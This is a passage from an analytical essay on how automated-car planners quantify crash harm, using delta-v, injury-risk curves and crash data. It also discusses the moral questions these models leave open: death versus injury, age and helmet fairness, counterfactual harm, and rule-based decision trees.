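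$$\Delta v_A = \sqrt{v_A^2 - 2\,v_A v_B \cos\alpha + v_B^2}\;\times\;\frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the masses of the two road users, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ are their speeds just before impact. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) reuses the formula and defines $\alpha$ as the angle between the two velocities. The square root is the speed of one road user relative to the other. If both are going the same way, $\alpha$ is 0 and the root is the difference between their speeds. In a head-on collision, $\alpha$ is 180 degrees and the root is the sum of their speeds.

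The fraction at the end divides this relative speed between the two. It follows from the conservation of momentum, assuming they stay together after the impact. The lighter one changes velocity more. If two 1,500 kg cars meet head-on at 10 m/s each, both have a delta-v of 10 m/s. If a 15,000 kg lorry replaces one of the cars, the remaining car's delta-v is 18.2 m/s and the lorry's is 1.8 m/s.

The planner then converts delta-v into harm:

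$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1\,\Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

This is the same S-shape as before. The coefficient $c_0$ determines how large delta-v must be before serious injury becomes likely, and $c_1$ determines how steeply the likelihood rises. The last term, $c_{\text{area}}$, corrects for the part of the vehicle that is hit, and a larger value raises $H$. A side impact can be worse than a frontal one because only a door separates the occupant from the other vehicle.

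Geisslinger and colleagues fitted these coefficients to the American CRSS records, measuring harm as the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. They fitted one curve for protected road users, such as people in cars and lorries, and another for unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Two people with the same delta-v can therefore have very different values of $H$.

The records were also biased. Every human-driven car has a driver, but many have nobody in the front passenger seat, so a crash on the driver's side is more likely to injure somebody. A planner that copied this pattern would treat a blow to the passenger's side as less harmful even when someone was sitting there. Geisslinger and colleagues reduced the bias by giving both sides of the car the same values.

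In defining $H$, they deliberately leave out a person's age, gender and quality of life, as well as property damage, which they think must always rank below injury. They also decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

The planner calculates risk by multiplying the harm $H$ by the probability of the collision at each moment along a trajectory. For each road user it keeps the highest product rather than the sum, because the probabilities at successive moments are not independent. The danger of hitting a pedestrian after 1.0 seconds is largely the same as the danger of hitting that pedestrian after 1.1 seconds, so adding them would count it twice.

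Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner ignores how unequal a collision can be. They point out that when the front of one car hits the driver's door of another, the people behind the door are usually hurt more, and that a cyclist suffers far more than the people in the car that hits her. This objection seems mistaken about the harm formula, because the masses, the correction for impact area and the separate curve for unprotected people all give the two sides of a collision different values. Their other complaint, about probability, is stronger. They argue that a driver who has the automated car in a blind spot is less able to predict what it will do.

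### A pedestrian and a wall

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still. The pedestrian's speed is zero, so the square root is simply 10 m/s. The pedestrian's delta-v is

$$\frac{1500}{1500 + 75} \times 10 \approx 9.5 \text{ m/s}$$

and the car's is

$$\frac{75}{1500 + 75} \times 10 \approx 0.5 \text{ m/s}$$

The pedestrian goes from standing still to nearly the speed of the car, while the people inside feel a bump.

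If the same car hits a solid wall at 10 m/s, the wall and the ground behind it act as an enormous mass. The fraction is then practically 1, and the car's delta-v is 10 m/s, slightly more than the pedestrian's. But the passenger is much safer than the pedestrian, because the car gives the passenger more distance to stop. The average acceleration is $\Delta v^2 / 2d$, where $d$ is the distance over which the velocity changes. If the crumpling bonnet and stretching seat belt allow the passenger half a metre, this is about ten times gravity. If the bumper brings the pedestrian's leg up to speed within five centimetres, it is about ninety times gravity. The belt also spreads the force over the chest and pelvis, and the airbag keeps the head away from hard surfaces.

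The preprint gives the formula for $H$ without its fitted coefficients, although the planner's code is public as TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*. For the pedestrian, we can instead use the curve that Campolettano and colleagues use. It takes the car's impact speed rather than the pedestrian's delta-v, but this makes little difference because the car is so much heavier. The curve gives 16 per cent at the impact speed of 36 km/h and 15 per cent at the delta-v of 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). For the passenger, the table below uses coefficients invented for illustration: $c_0$ = 6, $c_1$ = 0.2 per m/s and no correction for a frontal impact.

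| Person | Delta-v | Coefficients | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian whom the car hits | 9.5 m/s | Published | 0.15 |
| Passenger in that car | 0.5 m/s | Invented | 0.003 |
| Passenger when the car hits a wall | 10 m/s | Invented | 0.018 |

With these figures, a planner that counts everyone equally would crash the car into the wall if the alternative carried more than about a one-in-eight chance of hitting the pedestrian.

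Even the 0.003 for the passenger in the second row is mostly an artefact of the logistic curve, which approaches zero but never reaches it. With these coefficients, the curve gives 0.0025 when delta-v is zero. The published pedestrian curve also gives a 1.4 per cent chance of serious injury from a car that isn't moving. This error hardly matters at 36 km/h, but it accounts for most of the result at walking pace.

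The example also shows why it matters whether the reported delta-v is the car's or the pedestrian's. Waymo calls delta-v one of the most important predictors of injury in crashes between vehicles, and publishes the share of its collisions with a delta-v below 1 mph. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 32 km/h changes its own velocity by slightly less than 1 mph, so the collision would rank among the least severe if judged by the car's delta-v.

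### Which injuries count as harm

The $H$ in this model is the probability that a collision causes at least one serious injury, but the planner uses it as an amount of harm. This works tolerably well, since faster impacts make serious injuries both more likely and, on average, worse. But the result depends on the minimum injury severity the researchers choose. At 36 km/h, the formulas in Campolettano and colleagues' paper give a 58 per cent chance of at least a moderate injury, a 16 per cent chance of at least a serious one and a 2 per cent chance of death.

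How severe an injury must be to count as harm can change what the car does. Suppose it can either hit a pedestrian for certain at 21 km/h or take a path with a 40 per cent chance of hitting her at 50 km/h. If harm means at least a moderate injury, the probability of harm is 0.36 for the certain collision and 0.31 for the other path, so the car takes the other path. If harm means at least a serious injury, the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.14, so the car takes the certain collision. Both definitions are entirely physical and use the same crash records.

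One advantage of treating $H$ as a probability is that its total is meaningful. If each collision involves one person, the total is the model's expected number of seriously injured people. In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) compared the Munich planner with their modified version in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Their version lowered the total from 22.35 to 18.16 but slightly raised the part that fell on vulnerable road users, from 3.11 to 3.45. We can't tell from physical measures alone whether this change was an improvement.

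### How well the curves predict

The most useful way to check an injury curve is to compare it with one fitted to different crashes. Monfort and Mueller fitted a curve to 202 American collisions, most of them in Michigan, in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit somebody aged 16 or over. The table applies their formula and the German one to the pedestrian from the braking example, who steps out 10 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. The American column uses the sample's averages for the pedestrian's age and sex and the height of the car's bonnet.

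| Delay before braking | Speed at impact | Serious injury, German records | Serious injury, American records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 km/h | 6% | 8% |
| 0.2 s | 32 km/h | 13% | 19% |
| 0.5 s | 43 km/h | 25% | 39% |
| 1 s | 50 km/h | 35% | 55% |

On both curves, a delay of a fifth of a second roughly doubles the danger, but by 50 km/h the curves are 20 percentage points apart. Monfort and Mueller think the difference comes largely from the size of American vehicles. A tall, flat front strikes a pedestrian higher on the body and is more likely to throw them forward into the road than to roll them onto the bonnet. When they recalculated their curve for the bonnet height of a typical passenger car, it came close to the German one, for which 87 per cent of the vehicles were passenger cars. The match is encouraging because the two sets of records come from different countries and investigators.

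A weakness of the delta-v formula is that it includes the vehicle's mass but not its shape. If a car hits a standing pedestrian at 36 km/h, increasing the car's mass from 1,500 to 2,500 kg raises the pedestrian's delta-v only from 9.5 to 9.7 m/s. Yet at that speed, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives about a 21 per cent chance of serious injury from a car of typical height and about 38 per cent from a typical pickup. Engineers know the bonnet height of the automated car they are designing, so they could easily correct for this.

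The sample of 202 crashes is small, and the estimate for speed has a wide margin of error. As speed increases from 36 to 50 km/h, the odds of a serious injury could rise by a factor of 2.6 to 5.5. The databases also contain too many severe crashes, partly because people are less likely to call the police about minor injuries. Monfort and Mueller gave the severe crashes less weight to compensate, and warn that the curves would otherwise exaggerate the danger.

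Another rough check is how the risk of death rises with speed. Under the fatality formula in Campolettano and colleagues' paper, death is 2.3 times as likely at 50 km/h as at 40 km/h, and 5.4 times as likely as at 30 km/h. These ratios fit the figures from Rosén and Sander that Davnall quotes. The match is weaker support than it looks, though, because both results come from German crash data.

Robotaxi companies have an interest in better curves. Waymo developed its models with VUFO, a German research partner, using the GIDAS records. In *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, Schubert, Babisch and colleagues describe these models, which include the pedestrian's age, sex and height relative to the bumper, and whether the vehicle was braking or accelerating before impact. They used data from 2,524 frontal collisions with passenger vehicles, but only 87 with heavy lorries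 and buses. Unlike Monfort and Mueller, they included children, who were at higher risk than young adults. The oldest pedestrians had the highest risk of serious injury.

Schubert and colleagues also found that heavy vehicles were more likely than cars to cause serious injuries at low speeds. The underside of the vehicle caused 20 per cent of the most severe injuries in collisions with heavy vehicles, compared with 6 per cent for passenger vehicles. A formula that treats a collision as one exchange of momentum accounts poorly for such injuries. The German speed curve gives a 3 per cent chance of serious injury for a blow at 11 km/h, about the speed that the Cruise taxi reached in San Francisco, but that figure is almost no help in estimating the danger of being dragged along the road.

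Waymo's *Protecting Vulnerable Road Users* (2024) describes how the company and the dashcam maker Nexar reconstructed 335 collisions between human-driven vehicles and pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists in six American cities. They then used injury models to estimate how dangerous each collision was. Campolettano and colleagues had earlier done the same with 42 pedestrian collisions in Los Angeles, from about 66 million miles of driving. The impact speeds ranged from 1.6 to 65 km/h, and the estimated chance of serious injury ranged from under 2 to about 55 per cent. These studies show what city collisions are like, including minor ones that police records miss. They can't show whether the injury models are accurate, because the injury estimates came from those models.

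Waymo says developers can use such data to test a driving system in simulation and compare its safety record with human drivers'. That comparison should include age because it makes the estimates more accurate. At 36 km/h, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a 30-year-old a 19 per cent chance of serious injury and a 70-year-old a 43 per cent chance. A planner that used the same formula in traffic would steer towards the younger person, all else being equal. Geisslinger and colleagues accept a less accurate estimate to avoid this.

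None of these curves can predict what will happen to one particular person. The German curve implies that about 16 of every hundred pedestrians hit at 36 km/h will be seriously injured, but it can't identify which 16. The curves can still be used to compare two speeds at which a car might hit the same pedestrian, because every curve rises with speed. Comparing a pedestrian with a passenger is harder because it relies on two curves fitted to different kinds of crash. If minor pedestrian collisions go unreported more often than minor crashes between cars, the pedestrian's risk will look too high relative to the passenger's. I would therefore trust these models more for deciding whether a car should slow down than for choosing between two people.

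### Why injury is easier to define than harm

Despite these faults, people can check the curves, which they couldn't do with any formula for harm in general. A broken thigh bone shows up on an X-ray regardless of who looks at it or what they think about cars. Doctors had been grading such injuries for decades before anyone wanted to program a car with the results, and the police and hospitals keep records of them. If a curve gives 16 per cent and the true figure is 25, researchers can find and correct the error.

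The cause of the injury is also easy to trace. A collision is over within seconds, and the speed, the masses and the point of impact account for much of what follows. Harm is harder to trace when a taxi arrives late and its passenger misses a job interview, stays unemployed and becomes depressed. The delay may have harmed her, but to be sure, one would have to know whether she would have got the job and liked it, and what else was going on in her life. Her friends might disagree about this even years later, and no planner could calculate it in a fraction of a second.

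People also agree more about physical injury than about most other harms. They argue over whether an insult, a loss of privacy or wounded pride is a harm at all, and how serious it is, but hardly anyone disputes that a stranger's broken leg is a harm. They agree most when comparing an injury with no injury, or a worse and a milder version of the same injury. They agree less when the injuries differ in kind or affect different people.

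A car that counts only bodily injury as harm avoids one problem that Isaac Asimov described in his story "Liar!" (1941). Asimov's robots obey a law that a robot "may not injure a human being" or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In the story, a robot that can read minds counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells everyone what they want to hear. The lies then hurt them more than the truth would have, and the robot breaks down when it sees that it will cause pain whether it speaks or stays silent.

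Asimov's law would fail on the road even if "injure" meant only bodily injury, because it is an absolute ban. Every car journey carries some chance of hurting somebody, so a car that refused all such risk could never drive. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the "freezing robot problem" and conclude that automated cars must accept some remaining risk. Asimov's law also forbids all injurious impacts alike, giving the car no reason to prefer one over another, whereas a harm formula at least allows degrees. With a formula, a car that can no longer avoid a pedestrian can still compare an impact at 21 km/h with one at 32 km/h, and brake to hit at the lower speed.

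## What moral questions does a physical definition leave open?

Choosing between two trajectories is easy when they differ only in how fast the car hits the same person. When the injuries or the people differ, the planner also needs a number for how bad each injury is. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) thinks the hardest technical task is predicting the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and the hardest moral task is rating how severe each outcome is.

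### Death, disability and broken legs

Geisslinger and colleagues decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but their planner treats the two as equal. It scores a collision by its chance of causing a MAIS3+ injury, a category that ranges from a broken thigh bone to death. A 10 per cent chance of a broken thigh bone therefore scores the same as a 10 per cent chance of death, which hardly anyone would defend. The equal scoring matters little when only one person is at risk, but it matters more when the car must choose between an impact that mostly breaks legs and one that mostly injures heads.

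Goodall would rank property damage below injury and injury below death. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), the transport minister's appointed panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry managers, uses the same order. But "injury" covers both a bruise and permanent paralysis. Some people would rather die than spend decades unable to move or speak, while others live with severe paralysis and value their lives. Crash records can't settle that disagreement. They also don't identify life-changing injuries very well, since an ankle fracture recorded as moderate may heal badly and leave somebody with a permanent limp. Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) notes that there is no common definition of a life-changing injury, so most studies of safe speeds use a 10 per cent risk of a MAIS3+ injury instead.

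Engineers who put numbers on injuries also decide how likely a minor injury must be to count as much as a small chance of death. If a death counts as much as 50 broken shins, a 2 per cent chance of death is as bad as a certain broken shin. The pedestrian whom a car hits at 36 km/h has a 58 per cent chance of at least a moderate injury, a 16 per cent chance of at least a serious one and a 2 per cent chance of death. She therefore has a 42 per cent chance of a moderate injury and a 14 per cent chance of a serious one that she survives. If a moderate injury counts as 1 and a serious one as 4, the injuries she survives add 0.98 to the expected harm. The chance of death adds 0.2 if a death counts as 10, 1.0 if it counts as 50, and 10 if it counts as 500. It therefore makes up about a sixth, half or nine-tenths of the total, depending on the number chosen for death.

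Even when people agree on the numbers, it's debatable whether a car should simply multiply severity by probability. In Goodall's example of a bus that veers into a car's lane on a bridge, the car can accept a moderate head-on crash or try to squeeze past, which will probably end in a severe crash. Suppose instead that squeezing past fails only one time in four, and that the severe crash is four times as bad as the moderate one. Both options then have the same expected harm, but a passenger could reasonably prefer either the certain smaller injury or the gamble.

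The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues multiplies harm by probability, but it also has a term for the greatest possible harm, however unlikely. That term would tip the balance towards the head-on crash. It must have only a small weight, because a planner that considered only the worst case would treat a one-in-a-billion chance of death like a one-in-ten chance.

### Adding people up

MAIS gives a person with two broken thigh bones the same score as a person with one, but a planner that totals $H$ across people counts two people with one broken thigh bone each as twice the harm of one such person. Each rule is convenient for the people who use it, but together they imply the odd view that suffering adds up across people but not within one person.

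Goodall's car could also veer off the bridge, which would guarantee a severe crash but involve one vehicle instead of two. He asks whether it matters if the bus has no passengers, or one, two or three. Suppose the car carries one passenger, and the head-on crash would moderately injure everybody in both vehicles. If a severe injury counts as four moderate ones, the totals are equal with three people on the bus, and with a fourth the car drives off the bridge. With 40 people on the bus, it would do so even if the fall were certain to kill its passenger and a death counted as 40 moderate injuries. By the same arithmetic, the car would sacrifice its passenger to prevent bruises if enough people would be bruised.

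Counting only MAIS3+ injuries (serious or worse) happens to prevent many minor injuries from outweighing a serious one, because bruises and broken shins are not counted at all. But the car may then break 40 shins to slightly reduce one person's risk of a broken thigh bone.

One could say instead that no number of minor injuries outweighs a death, but that enough injuries comparable to death, such as paralysis, can. Most people would agree when the outcomes are certain, since hardly anyone would let a man die to spare a stadium full of people a headache each. The rule fits driving less well, because the outcomes are uncertain. If it covered even tiny risks of death, the car would have to brake hard enough to bruise its passengers whenever that lowered anyone's risk of dying by one in a million. Engineers could apply the rule only above some probability of death, but they would have to choose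 that probability.

The Ethics Commission rejects "offsetting" lives, so a car may not sacrifice one person to save several. Yet it thinks software that minimises the number of victims could be justified if it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be. Its members could not agree on cases where several people are already in immediate danger.

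The comparison with vaccination is persuasive as long as everyone's risk falls equally. That stops being true once the software can recognise groups of people who are more easily injured than others.

### Accuracy against equal treatment

Age and sex affect how badly an impact injures someone. In American crash data from 1975 to 2010, NHTSA found that an occupant's risk of death from "similar physical insults" rises by an average of 3.11 per cent with each year of age. Compounded over 50 years, this would make a 70-year-old about 4.6 times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A woman's risk was on average 17 per cent higher than a man's at the same age, though the gap was larger among young adults and much smaller among the elderly. Goodall quotes quite different estimates from the safety researcher Leonard Evans, who puts the risk at 70 at three times the risk at 20, and a woman's risk at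 28 per cent above a man's.

There are similar differences outside the car. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* measured impacts between a robot and a pedestrian dummy. At 3.1 m/s (11 km/h), the estimated chance of a broken shin was 33 per cent, not adjusted for age or sex. The paper adds that women under 40 have 1.68 times the fracture risk of men under 40. Researchers routinely use such differences. Injury models in a report from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, include sex and being 65 or older alongside delta-v and seat-belt use.

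Ethics codes tell engineers to ignore these features. The Ethics Commission prohibits distinctions by age, gender or physical constitution in unavoidable accidents, and Lin cites a similar pledge against discrimination by members of the engineering institute IEEE. He imagines a car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman and would kill whichever one it hit. An injury model would predict death in both cases, so the usual argument for sparing the girl is that she has more years ahead of her. In a slower crash, a car that used age to predict injury would probably spare the woman because she is frailer, so taking age into account can lead to opposite policies.

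A planner that ignores age can increase the expected number of serious injuries. Suppose one trajectory has a 50 per cent chance of hitting a 70-year-old pedestrian and another has a 60 per cent chance of hitting a 30-year-old, both at 36 km/h. The planner chooses the first because a collision is less likely. By Monfort and Mueller's formula, that trajectory gives the 70-year-old about a 22 per cent chance of serious injury, while the other would give the 30-year-old about an 11 per cent chance. Treating the two people alike therefore nearly doubles the expected number of serious injuries.

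A defender of the accurate model could say that most people are young and later old, so a rule based on age evens out over a lifetime. That argument doesn't work for sex or permanent disability. A harder objection to answer is that cars may already treat pedestrians as more fragile than passengers, so it is unclear why they should ignore brittle bones. One answer is that nearly everyone is sometimes a pedestrian, so the rule doesn't disadvantage a fixed group. Another is that cameras can tell a pedestrian from a lorry far more reliably than they can tell a woman of 60 from a woman of 75.

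Leaving age and sex out of the model doesn't completely remove their influence. For example, a pedestrian's height affects where the bonnet strikes, and women are shorter than men on average, so a model that uses height still includes part of the difference between the sexes.

Safety researchers should still be allowed to use these features. In *TRL's Equitable Occupant Protection Report*, the British transport research company used crash records from 2013 to 2023 to look for unequal injuries among belted adults in front seats. Engineers need such comparisons to design belts and airbags that protect small or elderly people as well as they protect others. Frailty can also be a good reason to drive more slowly. The Road Safety Foundation suggests a maximum of 10 mph (16 km/h) on some British roads, including those where people are especially vulnerable. A car that slows down outside a care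 home makes the residents safer without putting anyone else in more danger. The Commission's ban does not seem to forbid this, because it concerns unavoidable accidents. It is worth making a car's harm estimates less accurate only where the car would use them to choose between people.

### The helmet problem

Motorcycle helmets raise the same conflict, except that riders can choose whether to wear one. Lin imagines a car that is about to crash and can swerve into either of two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without. The rider without a helmet would probably die if hit. In the version published by Zócalo Public Square, either rider would be badly injured if hit, but the one without a helmet would be injured more severely. In both versions, a car that minimises predicted injury steers towards the rider with the helmet, who took more care.

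In Goodall's version, the car minimises financial damage, so it hits the helmeted rider because a brain injury to the unhelmeted one would be expensive. It would make the same choice if it measured harm in injuries instead of dollars. The same reasoning would steer it towards the vehicle with the better safety rating. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, traces the problem to adding up benefits without regard to who receives them, so that riders without helmets may consistently gain while helmeted riders lose. A fleet of such cars would also fail the Ethics Commission's test, because it would not reduce everyone's risk equally.

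Lin worries that if cars prefer to hit whoever is better protected, some motorcyclists might stop wearing helmets and carmakers known for safety might lose customers. The incentive to ride without a helmet is probably tiny. If a helmet halves the chance of a serious injury in a crash, a rider is better off without it only if wearing it more than doubles the chance of crashing. The rule can affect only crashes in which a car has to choose between two riders and just one has a helmet, which must be a minute share of all motorcycle crashes. Some riders might react to a frightening headline anyway, but the stronger objection is that the rule is unfair even if no one stops wearing a helmet.

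Some people would have the car hit the rider without a helmet because he behaved recklessly. Lin points out that this bases the decision on what the rider deserves rather than on harm. It also fits poorly with *Crashing into the Unknown*, in which Gurney (2016) expects that society will want cars to minimise harm regardless of fault. This view of what the rider deserves is also harsh, because someone without a helmet mainly endangers himself, unlike a rider who causes the emergency, and no court would punish him with a serious head injury.

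The car could also choose at random. Participants in a poll on the robotics website Robohub preferred this to an informed decision, though the readers of one website are not a representative sample. If hitting the helmeted rider caused a serious injury 30 per cent of the time, and hitting the other rider did so 60 per cent of the time, a coin toss would average 45 per cent. That is 15 more serious injuries in every hundred crashes than always hitting the helmeted rider. Lin objects that a random choice settles a matter of life and death without deliberation. But people can deliberate and decide that a lottery is fairest, so the extra injuries seem a better reason to hesitate.

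Engineers could instead leave helmets out of the model, as Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age. The riders then count equally, and the car takes whichever path lets it brake harder. This seems better than a coin toss, because the car still uses physical differences unrelated to how careful each rider was.

A physical definition of harm doesn't settle which kinds of protection an automated car should take into account. A helmet and a car body are both protection that somebody paid for. A model that ignored both would treat a cyclist as if she were as well protected as the driver of an SUV, which would be dangerous for cyclists. A model that counted both would give the car a reason to hit a helmeted rider rather than one without a helmet, because the helmet reduces the expected harm. A reasonable compromise is to count the broad type of road user and ignore what individuals within that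 type have bought or put on, though the physics of a collision gives no reason to draw the line there.

### Injuries outside the collision

A model that handled all of this well would still miss injuries that a manoeuvre causes indirectly. The Ethics Commission wants cars to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. But it admits that the rule is doubtful if the damaged property is a road tanker that spills oil, or if the damage brings down the power grid of a metropolitan region. The Commission concedes that consistently minimising injuries requires estimating those that follow from property damage. It keeps the rule because engineers can implement it now and it offers the greatest reduction in accidents in most cases.

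Suppose a car can avoid hitting a pedestrian at 36 km/h only by ramming a roadside cabinet, which would cut off electricity to 100,000 people. Hitting the pedestrian carries a 16 per cent chance of a serious injury. The power cut does more harm if it seriously injures more than one in 625,000 of the people affected, perhaps because a home ventilator stops or someone falls on dark stairs. That rate is plausible, but the planner has no information about what is inside the cabinet.

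Delay can also harm people. If a car stops after a light collision and blocks an ambulance in a narrow street, the patient may die without any change in velocity. The car still looks safe by the collision formula, since a stationary car is unlikely to hurt anyone. Lin says expected harm also depends on the distance to the nearest hospital, so the same impact may be worse on a remote road than in a city.

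Goodall notes that sudden braking can give the passengers whiplash. A planner can account for that injury and for the risk that the driver behind hits the car. Harm is harder to account for if that driver stops in time but the next one does not, because the crash is then between two vehicles that the automated car never touched. A planner that scores only its own car's collisions counts the resulting injuries as zero.

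Engineers can deal with the worst of these omissions by adding fixed penalties for getting close to a tanker, blocking a vehicle with a siren or braking harder than necessary in dense traffic. They still have to choose the size of each penalty and how far ahead to count consequences. An injury ten minutes later is just as bad as an immediate one, so the only reason to stop after a few seconds is that the planner can't predict any further.

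### Harmed compared with what?

If a car brakes for a child and bruises its passenger, has it harmed the passenger? Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely discussed in philosophy, an event harms you if you would have been better off without it. Whether the braking harmed the passenger then depends on what the car would otherwise have done.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a driver called Bob whose automated car detects a stationary car on a motorway. The cars will collide in eight seconds, but the system's standard allows a driver ten seconds to take over. Without alerting him, the car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob. If it had done nothing, both drivers would have had much worse injuries. Bob claims that the car harmed him because, if it had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without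 getting hurt.

The car left Bob better off than if it had done nothing but, if he is right about his driving, worse off than if it had alerted him. The comparative account doesn't specify which alternative to use.

The account also has trouble with back-up causes. If a car kills a man whom a lorry would have killed a second later, he would have been no better off without the car, so the account implies that the car did not harm him. It also counts every withheld benefit as a harm. A car that stayed in its lane when it could have shielded a cyclist from a lorry would have harmed her. This leaves out Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to help them, as does a cost function that only totals the expected injuries.

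Beckers and colleagues try to solve these problems by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person, and comparing it with a default utility. In Bob's case, no injury is worth 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the stationary car 0. On their definition, an action harms someone if

- the outcome is worse than the default, and
- the action, instead of some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one.

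The second condition uses a technical idea of causation that lets us imagine the action removed while keeping some other facts fixed. In the lorry example, we keep the fact that the lorry did not kill the man, since he was already dead. If we then remove the car, he survives, so the car caused his death. In Bob's case, we likewise keep the fact that his car never hit the stationary one and remove the crash into the fence, which leaves him unhurt. If the default is no injury, the car harmed him.

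Beckers and colleagues also define "strict" harm, which requires that the alternative would not in fact have been worse. Doing nothing would have been worse for Bob, so the manufacturer can say that its car harmed him but was justified. If alerting him counts as an available alternative, and he would have escaped, the car strictly harmed him. The definition identifies what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about but does not settle it. The definition also explains why the car did not harm the cyclist it failed to shield, provided the default does not include such help.

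Richens, Beard and Thompson's *Counterfactual harm* (2022) objects that this definition is too permissive, because an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful in the ordinary sense. Their own account compares what someone did with a default action. Beckers and colleagues reply that the default action could then never harm anyone, even though a doctor who follows the guidelines and triggers a rare allergic reaction has clearly harmed the patient. This reply matters for cars, because if the default were to brake in the lane, a car that did so would not count as harming anyone, even if it ran someone over.

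A company could also choose the default utility that suits it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a helmeted motorcyclist's yearly risk of serious injury is 10 in 10,000 among human drivers, 4 among automated cars that ignore helmets, and 5 among automated cars that minimise total injury. The cars that minimise total injury make her safer than human drivers would, but less safe than cars that ignore helmets would. Beckers and colleagues see this room for disagreement about the default as an advantage of their definition. But companies usually compare their cars with human drivers, and that comparison would hide the additional risk of 1 in 10,000 that she faces because the cars don't ignore her helmet.

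A planner that only minimizes total harm doesn't need a default, because it compares trajectories only with one another. It needs one if engineers add a rule such as "never make a bystander worse off", because the software must then compare each trajectory with what the bystander could otherwise expect.

### When the weights make no difference

In some situations, a physical definition is enough because none of these disagreements affects what the car should do. If one trajectory gives everybody an equal or lower risk of every grade of injury, it is the better one whether a death counts as 10 moderate injuries or 500, and whether or not the model includes age. Braking earlier for a pedestrian is usually such a case, as long as nobody is close behind. Uber's car in Tempe could have braked gently several seconds before the collision, and it should have, regardless of how these disagreements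 are settled.

Engineers could test how much a car's choices depend on the disputed values. They could run the planner on thousands of recorded situations with several values for a death, with and without helmets, and with and without a penalty for blocking an ambulance. If the planner chooses the same trajectory in a situation whichever values it uses, the disagreement doesn't affect what the car does there. If the trajectory changes, engineers can see which value changed it and how many injuries of each kind are at stake. More crash data would improve those injury estimates, but it would not show which value to use.

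## Can the choice be written as a decision tree or a list of priorities?

Once engineers have settled what counts as harm, they still have to turn it into instructions. The most direct kind is a hard-coded rule, an instruction that programmers write in advance, as opposed to behaviour that software learns from data. Programmers can arrange several such rules as a series of yes-or-no questions, which makes a decision tree. A short one covers the standard dilemma case, in which a pedestrian steps in front of the car:

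1. Can the car stop in its lane before it reaches the pedestrian? If so, it brakes. If not, go to question 2.
2. Is there clear space beside the lane that the car can reach in time? If so, it steers there. If not, go to question 3.
3. Would leaving the lane damage only property? If so, the car leaves the lane. If not, go to question 4.
4. Would leaving the lane endanger a person? If so, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can. If not, because only an animal is in the way, it leaves the lane.

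Anyone can check this tree without knowing how to program, but whom the car protects can depend on what "a person" means in it. Suppose the only way out of the lane ends in a barrier and would injure the passenger. The car stays in its lane and hits the pedestrian if "a person" includes the passenger, but hits the barrier if the term covers only people outside the car. A programmer could easily pick one of these meanings without noticing.

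### From 0.49 to 0.51

Each branch of the tree depends on a yes-or-no answer, but perception software outputs probabilities. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, and the car reacts instantly. It cannot stop in time, but it can just manage to steer around her onto the pavement, where its cameras have detected a dark shape that may be a bin or a crouching person. The programmers have set the software to treat an object as a person if the probability that it is one is 0.5 or more.

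If the estimated probability that the shape on the pavement is a person is 0.49, the software treats the shape as property and the car swerves, but at 0.51 it treats the shape as a person and the car brakes. A passing shadow could shift the estimate by 0.02 and change which manoeuvre the car makes. On the German injury curve, someone hit at 50 km/h has a 35 per cent chance of serious injury, while the pedestrian has a 6 per cent chance if the car brakes and hits her at 21 km/h. Swerving at 0.49 therefore carries about a 17 per cent chance (0.49 × 35 per cent) of seriously injuring somebody on the pavement, nearly three times the risk of braking.

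A threshold of 0.5 is also too high. With these figures, swerving is more dangerous than braking once the shape has more than about a 17 per cent chance of being a person. If the pedestrian is 8 metres away instead of 10, a braking car still hits them at 29 km/h, and the right threshold rises to about 30 per cent. A tree with the right threshold for every speed and distance would amount to the risk calculation it was supposed to replace.

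The estimate also changes while the car is moving. If the planner runs ten times a second and receives 0.49, 0.51 and then 0.48, the car starts to swerve, switches to braking and then swerves again, and does neither well. Programmers can make the car wait for a steady reading, but then it hits the pedestrian harder. If they make it stick to its first decision instead, it ignores better information.

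### Ranking the rules

Trees also grow quickly. Four yes-or-no questions can have up to 16 combinations of answers, and twenty can have more than a million. A list of priorities is more compact, because the planner scores each trajectory against every rule and compares the scores in order of importance. In a strict order, it compares scores on the second rule only if the trajectories tie on the first, so no gain on a lower rule can outweigh a loss on a higher one. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic because it works like a dictionary, which puts "azure" before "bad" whatever letters follow the first.

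Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a system of this kind that they used on automated cars at nuTonomy, owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. Each rule is a function that gives a possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. They advise against yes-or-no scores. If breaking a 45 km/h limit adds one point regardless of speed, a car already over the limit can't lower its score by slowing down, so it is better to score how long the car exceeds the limit and by how much.

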